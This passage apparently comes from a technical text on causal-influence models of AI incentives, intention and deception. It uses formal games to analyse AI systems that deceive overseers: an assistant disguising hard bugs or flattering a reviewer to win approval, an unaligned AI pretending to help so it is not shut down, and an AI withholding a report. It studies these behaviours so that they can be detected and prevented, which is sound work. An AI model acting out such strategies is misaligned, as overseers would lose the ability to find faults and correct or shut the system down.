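| Program's condition (X) | Easy | 1 | 0 |
| Program's condition (X) | Hard | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Overseer's feedback (H) | Easy | 1 | 0.7 |
| Overseer's feedback (H) | Hard | 0.7 | 0 |

In the top row, the assistant makes an honest repair but the program stays broken, as it would have under a disguise, and both kinds of overseer reject it. With a hard bug, the program is broken whichever action the assistant takes, so the program's condition makes no difference. A single difference is enough for an incentive, so the assistant has an incentive on both variables. It has no incentive on the bug's difficulty because, although it would earn 1 instead of 0.94 if every bug were easy, its decision cannot make a bug easier.

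The definition requires only that the two expectations differ, so a variable may meet it even if the agent would be better off without influence over that variable. Ward and colleagues restate the definition without conditioning on what the agent observes, so their version can miss an incentive if a gain after one observation exactly cancels a loss after another.

### The path criterion

Carey and colleagues prove that, for a diagram with one decision, it is possible to tell whether such an incentive can exist without knowing any numbers. An instrumental control incentive on $X$ is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility variable:

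D ⇢ … → X → … → U

Here the dotted arrow stands for any chain of causal arrows, not an information link. The path may also end at X if X is a utility.

If there is no such path, either the decision cannot influence $X$, so $X_d$ is just $X$, or $X$ cannot influence utility, so its value makes no difference. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal for any choice of functions and probabilities. A designer who is sure that the diagram's arrows are correct can therefore rule out the incentive without estimating how gullible the overseer is or how often bugs are hard.

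A path shows only that at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces an incentive, and that choice may not describe the real system. If the overseer in the coding case approved everything, the assistant would have no incentive to influence the feedback, even though a diagram with the same arrows would still contain a path. The criterion also doesn't measure the size of an incentive. A disguise that raises the expected reward by 0.14 and one that raises it by a millionth can have identical diagrams, and Everitt and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

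The criterion is "complete" in the sense Carey (2024) uses in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, meaning that it rules out an incentive whenever the diagram's structure alone is enough to do so. Ruling out more incentives requires further facts about the functions or probabilities.

### Why the same criterion applies to intention

Ward and colleagues prove two theorems that link intention to the same paths. Under the soundness theorem, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome of a variable $O$, a directed path runs from its decision through $O$ to one of its utilities. This holds for every policy, optimal or not.

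The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent intends an outcome of $O$ but its decision has no path to $O$. Then $O$ takes the same value under the actual policy and the reference policy in every setting. Guaranteeing that value changes nothing, so $O$ can be dropped from the set of guaranteed outcomes, which contradicts the requirement that the set be minimal. If $O$ instead has no path to utility, guaranteeing its value cannot change the agent's utility, so $O$ can again be dropped.

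The burglar example from the previous section is consistent with this theorem. The alarm stays silent whether he cuts the power or stays at home, yet he intends it to be silent. The path exists because cutting the power affects the alarm, which affects his payoff.

Conversely, the completeness theorem shows that if a diagram has a path from the decision through $O$ to a utility, then some choice of functions and probabilities, together with some policy and setting, makes the agent intend an outcome of $O$. Ward and colleagues prove this with an example in which each variable on the path has a highest and a lowest value and passes on whichever of the two it receives. Any other utilities are constant. The agent chooses the highest value, and all the reference policies choose the lowest. A reference policy therefore earns the minimum utility, but guaranteeing the highest value of $O$ would raise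 this to the maximum, so the agent intends this outcome of $O$.

The same construction also produces an instrumental control incentive, because the optimal policy earns the maximum utility, and letting $O$ respond to the lowest choice reduces the agent's utility to the minimum.

Intention and the incentive share a criterion because both definitions replace the value of a single variable, $O$. In the definition of intention, the agent follows the reference policy, but $O$ keeps the value it would have had under the actual policy. In the definition of the incentive, the agent follows an optimal policy, but $O$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision. Either replacement can affect utility only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision to utility through $O$.

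Once the diagram's numbers are filled in, incentive and intention can give different results. In the recommender example, there is an incentive to influence whether the user watches, because both optimal policies would earn less if the user responded as though the algorithm had shown only comedy. But if the reference policy is the helpful one, the algorithm that always shows addictive content intends nothing.

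The opposite disagreement, where an agent intends an outcome without having an instrumental control incentive on it, is more troubling for oversight. Suppose a maintenance agent earns a reward of 1 if a sensor detects a finished repair or if the overseer signs the job off. It can do the repair, talk the overseer into signing, or do nothing. Repairing is optimal and always triggers the sensor, so the signature makes no difference under that policy. The definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the signature. Yet an agent that talks the overseer into signing also earns 1, and it intends the signature if the reference policy is to do nothing. An agent can therefore intend to influence its overseer even when a calculation shows no incentive, whereas a missing path in the diagram rules out both the incentive and the intention.

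### Feedback with and without a reward attached

In the coding diagram, both paths from the assistant's decision to its reward pass through the overseer's feedback. Now suppose that the developer stops basing the reward on the feedback. The assistant earns 1 if the program works, as determined by tests it cannot affect, and the overseer still comments on the program. The diagram becomes

B ⇢ D → X → U, with B → X, X → H and D → H

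No arrow leaves H, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on the feedback, whatever the functions and probabilities are. By the soundness theorem, the assistant also cannot intend to win approval under any policy.

This does not make the assistant honest. It now gets no reward for a hard bug whether or not it disguises the bug, so an assistant that already disguised hard bugs would lose nothing by continuing, and hurried overseers would still approve broken programs. Carey separately defines an impact incentive as an agent's tendency to influence something, whether or not doing so helps it gain utility. This better fits the previous section's example, in which confident comments make reviewers careless without affecting the assistant's reward.

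Deleting the arrow from D to H instead, as in the first section, leaves H on the path D → X → H → U. The incentive to influence the feedback therefore remains, as it should, because the assistant wins approval by producing working programs. An honest assistant has this incentive too, so finding it is not evidence of manipulation.

A more informative diagram would add a variable M for the overseer's false impression of the program, with arrows D → M → H. The path through M would show that the assistant might gain by misleading the overseer, while the path through X would stand for legitimate work. As with intention, the result depends on which events the modeller gives their own variables.

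Indirect paths count too. If an engineer uses the overseer's comments to revise the tests, there is again a path from the feedback to the reward. The guarantee covers only the arrows the developer has drawn, and a later section examines how useful it is as a certificate.

### More than one decision

The definition and criterion above apply to an agent that makes one decision. For an agent that makes a series of decisions, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to adapt the analysis. A modeller can fix the policies for all but one decision and study that one, or treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision.

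Holding the other decisions fixed can hide a plan that needs several steps. Suppose the coding assistant first chooses whether to flatter its overseer, and then whether to repair or disguise a program. The overseer is hurried if flattered and thorough otherwise. As before, one bug in five is hard.

| | Always repair | Repair easy bugs, disguise hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| No flattery | 0.8 | 0.8 |
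| Flattery | 0.8 | 1 |

Flattery gains nothing if the modeller assumes that the assistant always repairs, and disguising hard bugs gains nothing if the modeller assumes that it never flatters. The assistant gains only by doing both. Treating the whole policy as one decision reveals an incentive to control the overseer's attentiveness, because the optimal policy would earn 0.8 instead of 1 if the overseer stayed thorough. But the modeller can then attribute the incentive only to the policy as a whole, not to a particular decision.

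*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the single-decision analysis one step at a time. MONA is a training method that optimises each action only for that action's reward, which can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to control the states and rewards of all later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has none of these incentives, though it still has an incentive to control the reward and approval for its current step. The agent would no longer benefit from flattery as preparation for a later disguise, but it could still benefit from flattery that won immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an incentive to manipulate the approving overseer remains.

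A general criterion for instrumental control over several decisions is harder to find. Ward and colleagues leave extending their definition to future work. Carey's thesis discusses incentives with several decisions but claims complete criteria only for one decision. Everitt and colleagues report a complete criterion for a different quantity, the value of information, which is how much an agent gains by observing a variable. Their criterion covers a single agent that makes several decisions and remembers enough of what it knew earlier.

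Other agents add a further difficulty because they may adapt. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a type of reinforcement learner in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility depends on how well its scores predict the real reward. No path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to the actor's utility. But the critic adjusts its scores to the rewards that follow, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

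A human overseer can adapt in a similar way. In the earlier game, where inspecting lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.1, neither side sees the other's choice, so no arrow runs from the assistant's decision to the choice to inspect. The criterion therefore rules out an incentive to control inspection. In equilibrium the overseer always inspects, and the assistant's payoff is 0.8. The outcome changes if the overseer learns the assistant's policy before deciding how closely to look. If the assistant disguises only 40% of hard bugs, skimming gives the right verdict 92% of the time, so the overseer skims rather than inspecting for a payoff of 0.9. The assistant's payoff rises to 0.88. It gains by making the overseer less careful, even though the diagram has no path from its decision through the choice to inspect. Everitt and colleagues suggest using the single-decision criterion only when nothing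 else in the system adapts to the change under consideration, and this condition fails when the overseer learns from experience.

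## Can an incentive to deceive be defined without beliefs or intentions?

An incentive to deceive can be defined in terms of how a target would act if it could see the truth, without reference to anyone's beliefs or intentions. This approach is attractive for AI systems because a trained system's intentions are hard to establish, and some people doubt that it has any. Biologists have the same difficulty with animals, and call deception "functional" when they identify it by its effects alone.

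In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues adapt a functional definition of deception from research on animal signals. An AI system deceives a person if the person responds to its signal in a way that would be appropriate if some claim were true, the claim is false, and the response benefits the system. Withholding a signal also counts, because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them. Requiring a benefit, such as higher reward, separates deception from error. Developers cannot remove every error, but they control what benefits the system.

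*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives a formal definition partly inspired by this one. The formal version drops the explicit requirement of a benefit and instead compares equilibria.

### Influence, signalling and deception

The causal games in the 2022 paper use conditional probabilities instead of structural functions. In these games, a signaller (S) may deceive a target (T). The definition has three stages, starting with influence.

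At a Nash equilibrium, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if the variable would have been different had the agent followed some worse policy. Let $\pi$ be the equilibrium, and let $\rho$ be a policy that is not agent $i$'s best response to the others' policies in $\pi$. If the agent followed $\rho$ and the others adapted to it, they would follow some best response $\pi'_{-i}$. Agent $i$ has an incentive to influence $X$ if, for some such $\rho$,

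$$X(\pi) \neq X(\rho, \pi'_{-i}) \quad \text{for every best response } \pi'_{-i} \text{ to } \rho$$

The other two stages use a "revealed game", which is the original game with an added information link, V ⇢ D(T), so that the target directly observes the variable in question, $V$. The signaller has an incentive to signal $V$ if it has an incentive to influence the target's decision in the original game but has none at any equilibrium of the revealed game. If letting the target observe $V$ removes the incentive, the influence presumably worked through information about $V$.

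The signaller has an incentive to deceive the target about $V$ if it has an incentive to signal $V$ and the target would act differently if it observed $V$ while everyone else's policy stayed the same.

An agent therefore cannot have an incentive to deceive a target about something the target already observes, because the revealed game and the original game are then identical, and the influence cannot be present in one and absent from the other. "Signal" is broader here than in ordinary use, since an incentive to keep the target uninformed also counts as an incentive to signal.

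### The shutdown game

The main example in the 2022 paper has an AI system that is either aligned with a human's preferences ($V = 1$) or unaligned ($V = -1$), with equal probability. The AI knows which it is. It either helps ($D_S = 1$) or doesn't ($D_S = -1$). The human sees this and then leaves it running ($D_T = 1$) or shuts it down ($D_T = -1$). The utilities are

$$U_S = V \cdot D_S + 10 \cdot D_T \qquad U_T = V \cdot D_T$$

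An aligned AI prefers to help and an unaligned one prefers not to, but both value staying on ten times as much. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one running, and −1 for a mistake.

If the AI acts openly, helping only when it is aligned, the human's best response is to shut it down whenever it doesn't help. The table shows what happens if the human follows this rule.

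| AI's policy | AI's utility if aligned | AI's utility if unaligned | AI's average | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help only if aligned | 11 | −9 | 1 | 1 |
| Always help | 11 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

Openness is not an equilibrium, because an unaligned AI can raise its utility from −9 to 9 by helping. If the AI always helps, the human can't learn anything about $V$ from its behaviour. The human gets 0 on average whether they leave it running or shut it down, so their existing rule is still a best response. The second row is therefore an equilibrium.

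This equilibrium passes all three tests. First, the AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision, because acting openly would be worse for it and would lead the human to shut it down half the time rather than never. Second, this influence disappears in the revealed game, where the human shuts down exactly the unaligned AIs, whatever the AIs do. Third, the human never shuts the AI down, but would shut down an unaligned AI if they could observe $V$.

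The AI's average of 10 depends on how the human breaks a tie, since the human is indifferent between leaving a helpful AI running and shutting it down. Suppose the human shuts down half of the AIs that help and all of those that don't. An unaligned AI still does better by pretending (−1 against −9), so this is also an equilibrium, but the AI's average falls to 0. Both sides would then do better if the AI were open and the human responded optimally, which would give each of them 1. But that outcome is not an equilibrium, because an unaligned AI gains by pretending whenever helping raises its chance of staying on by more than a tenth.

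In the equilibria where the AI always helps, its average utility ranges from −8 to 10, while the human always gets 0. The incentive to deceive exists in all of them, because the human's decision never depends on $V$. In some other, odd equilibria, the AI never helps because the human would be more likely to shut down an AI that did. Ward and colleagues planned to use refinements of Nash equilibrium to select the more reasonable equilibria.

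The example of the human who shuts down half of the helpful AIs also shows that the definition has to compare behaviour case by case. A human who could observe $V$ would also shut down half of all AIs, so the overall frequencies are identical, but it would not be the same half. The 2022 paper treats two variables as equal only if they are certain to take the same value, and notes that structural causal games handle such comparisons better because all their randomness is in the background variables.

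A small change in the probability that the AI is aligned breaks the tie. At 0.6, the human strictly prefers to leave a helpful AI running, and always helping earns the AI 10.2. At 0.4, the human would shut down an AI that always helped. In equilibrium, an unaligned AI then helps only two-thirds of the time, the human leaves a helpful AI running only one time in ten, and the AI's average payoff is −8.2. Pretending to be aligned therefore loses nearly all of its high value when the overseer is slightly suspicious instead of slightly trusting.

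### The withheld report

A signaller can also keep a target from learning something that the signaller itself does not know. In another of the paper's games, an AI in a nuclear command system decides whether a human receives an intelligence report. The report predicts either an incoming attack ($V = 1$, with probability $p$) or none ($V = -1$), and the AI has not read it. The human then launches a strike ($D_T = 1$) or holds back ($D_T = -1$). The AI always wants to avoid a launch, so its utility is $-D_T$. The human wants to launch only if an attack is coming, so their utility is $V \cdot D_T$.

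A human who receives the report follows it, and one who doesn't has to rely on the prior probability.

| Probability that the report predicts an attack | AI's choice | Human's response | AI's average | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Reveal | Follow the report | −0.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Withhold | Launch | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Reveal | Follow the report | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Withhold | Hold back | 1 | 0.2 |

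The AI's choice flips when the human's prior probability of an attack is 0.5. Above that, an uninformed human would launch, so the AI reveals the report because a prediction of no attack could prevent the launch. The AI then has an incentive to signal but none to deceive. Below 0.5, an uninformed human would hold back, so the AI withholds the report and has an incentive to deceive. At exactly 0.5, the result depends on the equilibrium. The AI's incentive therefore changes with the human's prior, even though its goal stays the same.

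Ward and colleagues state that below 0.5 the AI withholds the report at every equilibrium. This holds only if the human responds sensibly to a missing report. Suppose the probability is 0.4 and the human's policy is to launch whenever no report arrives. Withholding then earns the AI −1 and revealing earns 0.2, so it reveals. The human never has to act on this policy and loses nothing by having it, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. A refinement that required sensible behaviour in every situation would exclude it, because a human who found the report missing would do better not to launch.

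Overseers can sometimes make such a threat credible by committing to it in advance. For instance, a developer could build a deployment process that automatically rejects any system whose audit log is missing. The system would then gain nothing by withholding the log, even if an overseer would be inclined to overlook its absence.

Game theorists call this pattern "revealing/denying", and it is not always sinister. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) describes an algorithm that searches game diagrams for such patterns. In one example, an employer-like "principal" makes a first offer that brings out information about an agent's type, then uses that information to make a second offer.

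It is arguable whether an AI that withholds an unread report is deceiving anyone, because it communicates nothing it knows to be false. The 2022 paper distinguishes a truthful agent, which accurately signals the facts, from an honest one, which accurately signals its own beliefs. A definition based on honesty would exclude this game. It would also offer weaker assurance, since a system could stay honest by manipulating its own beliefs, perhaps by deliberately not reading reports it would rather not pass on.

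### SmartVault and the word "incentive"

The third game, SmartVault, is based on an example by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A diamond is in a vault with probability 0.5. The AI knows whether it is there and can either report its location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand or make a plain statement about whether it is in the vault. The human then guesses. The AI earns 1 for giving the coordinates and 0 for a plain statement, while the human earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The diagram is

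V ⇢ D(S) ⇢ D(T) → U(T), with V → U(T) and D(S) → U(S)

In every equilibrium, the AI gives the coordinates, and the human can only guess and is right half the time. If the AI made true, plain statements instead, the human would always be right. That policy would be worse for the AI and would change the human's guesses, so the AI has an incentive to influence those guesses. A human who could see into the vault would be right regardless of the AI's output, so the case also meets the other two tests. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive under the 2022 definition.

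But the AI gains nothing from the human's guess. No path runs from D(T) to U(S), so if the human's policy is held fixed, the path criterion from the previous section rules out an instrumental control incentive on the guess. In the terms of *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021), keeping the human uninformed is not a tool for achieving utility. Kenton and colleagues' definition would not count it as deception either, because it requires the human's response to benefit the system. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, sets intentions aside but keeps the requirement of a benefit, so its definition would not count it either.

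This case meets the 2022 definition of an incentive because the definition requires only that some worse policy would change the target's behaviour, not that the policy is worse *because* the behaviour changes. In the shutdown game, acting openly lowers the AI's utility mainly because the human responds by shutting it down, whereas in SmartVault, speaking plainly does so because the developer rewards only coordinates.

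The problem is clearer if the developer in SmartVault also pays 1 for a true plain statement. Giving the coordinates every time is still an equilibrium, and under the definition the AI still has an incentive to deceive there, even though telling the truth plainly would earn it just as much. The worse policy that the definition requires is now to state the opposite of the truth every time. A human responding optimally to that policy would reverse each statement and always guess correctly, which does not happen when the AI gives coordinates.

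Carey's impact incentive suits SmartVault better because it covers side effects as well as means. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if, in some setting, every optimal policy makes the variable differ by more than a chosen threshold from its value under a baseline policy. This requires both the variable and one of the agent's utilities to be downstream of the agent's decision. Suppose the baseline policy is to make true plain statements, and the human believes plain statements and guesses "diamond" when given coordinates. In the original SmartVault, the only optimal policy is to give coordinates, which leads to a wrong guess whenever the vault is empty, so the agent has an impact incentive on the guess. In the changed version, the baseline policy is optimal, so the agent has no such incentive.

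"Incentive to deceive" is therefore a misleading description of SmartVault, although the lack of such an incentive doesn't make the human any better off. Ward and colleagues describe the deception as a side effect, and suggest that later definitions might separate intentional from unintentional deception along these lines. The distinction affects what a developer should do. Stopping the AI from gaining by the human's response could help in the shutdown game, but in SmartVault the AI gains nothing from that response, so the developer has to reward an intelligible answer more than an unintelligible one.

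### Truthful policies and the target's interest

The 2022 paper defines a truthful policy as one under which the target acts as if it had observed $V$, whichever best responses the other agents choose. A signaller whose policy at an equilibrium is truthful has no incentive to deceive. In a two-player game, a signaller with an incentive to signal has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy is not truthful. This equivalence can fail with more players, since a policy may inform the target at the actual equilibrium but not if a third agent switches to another best response.

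Ward and colleagues also argue that the target does best when told the truth. In all three of their games, the human's average payoff is 1 when the signaller is truthful. When the signaller is not truthful, the average is 0 in the shutdown game, 0.5 in SmartVault and, with the probabilities above, 0.2 in the game where the AI withholds the report.

The argument starts from the fact that extra information cannot hurt the target if everyone else's policy stays the same, because the target can ignore it. Under a truthful policy, the target already does as well as if it observed $V$. The other policies must be held fixed because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, more information can lower an agent's expected utility when others know about it and adapt.

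The theorem has a condition, which is that the signaller's decision affects the target's utility only through the target's own decision. The paper writes this as

$$\Pr(U_T \mid D_S, D_T) = \Pr(U_T \mid D_T)$$

Taken literally, this equation fails in the shutdown game. Suppose the AI acts openly and the human always leaves it running. The human's utility is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, but anyone who sees the AI help can tell that it is 1. The AI's action is evidence about the human's utility because both depend on $V$. The equation does hold if it is read causally, because forcing the AI to help while holding the human's decision fixed would not change the human's utility.

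This is a strange feature of the shutdown game, since the human gets nothing from the help itself. If each act of help were worth 3 to the human, an AI that always helped would give the human an average of 3. An AI that acted openly would give an average of 2.5, with 1 from correct shutdown decisions and 1.5 from help. The human would do better with the AI that pretends, because pretending requires it to do useful work.

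The theorem also needs $V$ to cover everything useful the signaller could convey. Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to deploy a program, and two independent facts matter, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The right decision on the minor fact gains the overseer 1 and the right decision on the major fact gains 3, while a wrong decision loses the same amount. The AI can report only one fact. If it truthfully reports the minor fact, the overseer gets 1 on average, compared with 3 if it reports the major fact. The published proof shows that a truthful policy does as well as that same policy would with $V$ revealed, but it doesn't compare policies that convey different information, such as these two.

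### Uninformed or mistaken?

The definition of deception also has problems when two facts matter. Suppose a program is correct with probability 0.8 and, independently, secure with probability 0.8. An AI wants approval and always reports that the program is fine. The overseer wants to approve only programs that are both correct and secure. Since 64% of programs are both, the overseer approves every program reported as fine.

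In the revealed game, where the overseer can observe correctness, the AI would still influence the decision by hiding security faults. By definition, then, the AI has no incentive to signal correctness, and so none to deceive the overseer about it. The same reasoning applies to security, so an AI that hides both kinds of fault counts as deceiving the overseer about neither. The definition gives the expected answer only if the modeller adds a single variable for whether the program is acceptable overall. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition cannot separate signalling from other influence on the same decision, and that making this distinction might require modelling beliefs explicitly.

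A Nash equilibrium also leaves out what the target believes about the signaller's policy, since the target's policy is a best response to what the signaller actually does. An AI that always states the opposite of the truth therefore counts as truthful in SmartVault, because a human who responds optimally reverses every statement. A real overseer who took the AI's statements at face value would be wrong every time.

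In the shutdown game, likewise, a human who understands the equilibrium knows that the AI always helps and that half of such AIs are unaligned. This human doesn't know whether the AI is aligned, but holds no false belief. A second human might wrongly think that the AI acts openly, take its help as proof that it is aligned, and leave it running every time. Both humans behave identically, so a definition based only on behaviour can't distinguish them, although only the second has been fooled.

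## What changes when deception requires belief and intention?

If deception requires belief and intention, a signaller deceives only when the target acts on a falsehood and that action is part of the signaller's reason for behaving as it does. Accidents and side effects no longer count as deception. The AI in SmartVault gains nothing from the human's guess, so it isn't deceiving the human.

Ward and colleagues took this requirement from philosophy in their 2023 paper on structural causal games. Citing the philosopher Thomas Carson, they define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use the same definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, citing James Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*.

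The traditional definition in Mahon's survey is stricter, because the deceiver must know or believe that the belief they cause is false. Carson relaxed this requirement to cover cases such as Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is in fact dangerous, Michael has deceived her by Carson's definition but not by the traditional one. Mahon is not persuaded by such cases and keeps the requirement in his own definition. His definition also requires the deceiver to cause the belief by producing evidence, so someone who implants a false belief by brain surgery does not deceive.

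Ward and colleagues follow Carson and have no evidence clause. For a proposition $\varphi$, such as "the signaller is strong", a signaller S deceives a target T about $\varphi$ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false;
3. S does not believe $\varphi$.

### Belief as acceptance

Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer who privately doubts a client's innocence can still accept it and build the whole defence on it. Ward and colleagues equate belief with acceptance. An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it knew $\varphi$ was true and would have acted differently had it known $\varphi$ was false. They argue that acceptance is what matters between agents that have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. This definition also avoids any claim about what goes on in an AI system's mind.

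Applying the test means imagining that the agent could observe whether $\varphi$ is true. Let $D_T$ be what the target actually does in some setting. Let $D_T^{\varphi}$ and $D_T^{\neg\varphi}$ be what it would do there if it observed that $\varphi$ was true or that it was false. The target believes $\varphi$ when

$$D_T = D_T^{\varphi} \quad \text{and} \quad D_T \neq D_T^{\neg\varphi}$$

Requiring belief and intention gives a better answer than the 2022 definition for the previous section's AI that hides faults of both correctness and security. Under the 2022 definition, that AI had no incentive to deceive about either. The overseer would still approve a program after observing that it was correct, since it would probably be secure too, but would reject one they observed to be incorrect. The overseer therefore believes that each program is correct and, by the same reasoning, that it is secure.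 The AI wants approval and says the same thing whatever it sees, so it deceives the overseer about correctness whenever a program is incorrect and about security whenever one is insecure.

### The war game

Ward and colleagues' main example is the war game described in the first section, in which a target may attack a signaller that has a 90% chance of being strong. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for choosing the action that suits its type. In the equilibrium described in that section, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats.

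Neither paper gives the signaller's expected utilities, but they can be calculated from the payoffs. The table compares always defending with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

| Signaller's type | Probability | Always defend | Honest | Honest, with "no attack" fixed when weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected utility | | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

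Always defending beats honesty by 0.1. If the target were certain not to attack a weak signaller, honesty would be the better policy, because a weak signaller could then retreat safely. A weak signaller therefore pretends to be strong because this may prevent an attack, so it intends not to be attacked. Sahbane and colleagues judge intention by this comparison with the honest policy. The comparison needs no such assumption about a strong signaller, because the target doesn't attack one under either policy.

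The target never attacks. It would act the same way if it observed that the signaller was strong, but would attack if it observed that the signaller was weak. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten. The mistake lowers the target's expected utility to 0.9, from the 1 it would earn against an honest signaller.

The signaller defends whatever its type, so its behaviour doesn't respond to the proposition that it is strong, and by the behavioural test it does not believe it. All three conditions hold when the signaller is weak. (Sahbane and colleagues write at this point that the signaller does not believe it is *weak*. This looks like a slip, since the false proposition is that it is strong, but the signaller believes neither, so their conclusion stands.)

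The weak signaller maintains the target's false belief by avoiding the retreat that would have revealed its weakness. It does not create the belief, because 90% of signallers are strong and the target would have held back even without a signal. Carson's fuller wording, which Cohen (2020) quotes in *Manipulation and Deception*, covers this case because it includes causing someone to "persist in believing" a falsehood.

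The game has a second equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target attacks only if the signaller defends. Always retreating earns the signaller 2.1 on average. Honesty would earn it 1.2 against this target, because a strong signaller that defended would be attacked. If strong signallers were guaranteed "no attack", always retreating would have no advantage over honesty, so strong signallers intend "no attack" and weak ones do not. The target still wrongly believes that each weak signaller is strong. But a weak signaller that retreats is doing what an honest one would do, and there is no deception under the definition. This equilibrium is odd, since the target attacks signallers that take the action strong ones prefer. Still, it means that the same game, with the same payoffs and the same false belief, can contain deception or not, depending on which equilibrium the agents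 play.

### Noisy messages and honest mistakes

Mahon's survey distinguishes two ways of misleading someone unintentionally. In the first, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. In the second, Steffi is mistaken about whether there is a talk on Friday, and Paul believes what she tells him. Ward and colleagues give an example of each kind.

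In the first example, a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield to another, but noise corrupts the message and the receiver forms a false belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mines are equally likely to be east or west, one message in ten arrives reversed, and the sender earns 1 if the receiver avoids the mines. Honest reports earn 0.9 on average. Always reporting "east" would earn 0.5, or 0.95 if the receiver were guaranteed to avoid the mines whenever they were in the west and the message arrived intact. With that guarantee, the sender would have no reason to be honest, so the guaranteed outcome is enough to explain its honesty. When the message arrives reversed, guaranteeing that the receiver turns the wrong way would only lower the sender's payoff, so the sender does not intend the wrong turn. The intention condition therefore fails, and the sender has not deceived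 the receiver.

The second example is a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate. The ball lands out, but the umpire sees it as in and calls it in. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player ends up with a false belief. However, the umpire would have called the ball out if they had seen it as out. This means the umpire believes the call, which rules out deception.

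The clause about the signaller's own belief matters only when the signaller has imperfect information, as the umpire does. To count as believing $\varphi$, a signaller must act differently from how it would act if it observed that $\varphi$ is false. A signaller that does observe that $\varphi$ is false cannot meet this condition, so it never counts as believing $\varphi$. This applies to the weak signaller in the war game because it knows its own type.

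The submarine example depends on the sender wanting the receiver to get it right. Suppose instead that an assistant honestly reports whether programs work and gets a reward of 1 for each approval. The overseer approves every program that the report describes as working. Four programs in five work, and one report in ten arrives reversed. Honest reporting then gets approval 74% of the time, 72% for working programs and 2% for broken ones whose reports were reversed. If the reference policy is to send no report and get no approval, silence would earn as much as honesty only if all of these approvals were guaranteed, including the 2% for broken programs. The assistant therefore intends the overseer to approve those broken programs. The overseer wrongly believes that they work and the assistant does not, so the assistant meets all three conditions for deception even though it reported every program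 honestly.

An auditor can avoid this result by using the honest policy as the only reference. An honest agent's policy is then compared with itself and has no advantage to explain, so the agent intends nothing and cannot deceive. This requires the auditor to identify the honest policy, which is easy in these games and harder for a system that writes free text.

### Intending a decision or intending a belief

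Ward and colleagues explain the submarine example by saying that the sender does not intend the target's false belief. But their intention condition mentions only the target's decision, and a sender can intend to cause one without intending to cause the other.

Suppose an overseer will approve a program only after seeing a good speed test, and wrongly assumes that the company's server can run the program. The assistant knows nothing about the server. It runs the test to win approval and truthfully reports a good result. It intends the approval, since it would not have needed the test if approval were guaranteed. The overseer believes that the server is suitable, because the overseer acts as though it is and would reject the program on learning otherwise. The assistant does not believe this, because its report would be the same whether or not the server were suitable. By the three conditions,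 the assistant has deceived the overseer about the server, even though it said nothing about the server and had no influence over it.

The philosophical formula gives the right answer here because it requires the deceiver to cause the false belief. Ward and colleagues describe their second condition as requiring that the target is caused to have a false belief, but as written it requires only that the target has one. Adding a causal clause does not solve the problem as long as belief means acceptance. If the assistant had sent no test result, the overseer would have rejected the program whatever the server was like, and so would not have counted as believing anything about the server. So by the behavioural test, the speed result does cause the belief.

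A separate variable for the overseer's opinion of the server would work. No path would run from the assistant's report to this variable, so by the soundness theorem the assistant could not intend any value of it. But someone would then have to measure the overseer's opinion by some means other than the decision, which the behavioural definition was meant to avoid.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, draw a related distinction using levels of deception from research on animals. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays, may only have learned that whining gets the door open. Smith and colleagues call this conditioned deception. They reserve "complex or tactical" deception for acting because of the effect on another's mental state, as when a poker player bluffs but would act differently with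 different beliefs about how the opponent would react. If the dog whines whether or not it needs the toilet, it meets the three conditions under either kind of deception, because it wants the owner to open the door and the owner wrongly thinks that it needs the toilet. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical, since a dog that keeps whining has probably just learned a habit.

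*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as requiring both an intent to mislead the recipient and an intent to achieve an objective. Ward and colleagues' intention condition covers only the intent to achieve an objective, so the intent to mislead has to be inferred from the target's false belief.

### What acceptance leaves out

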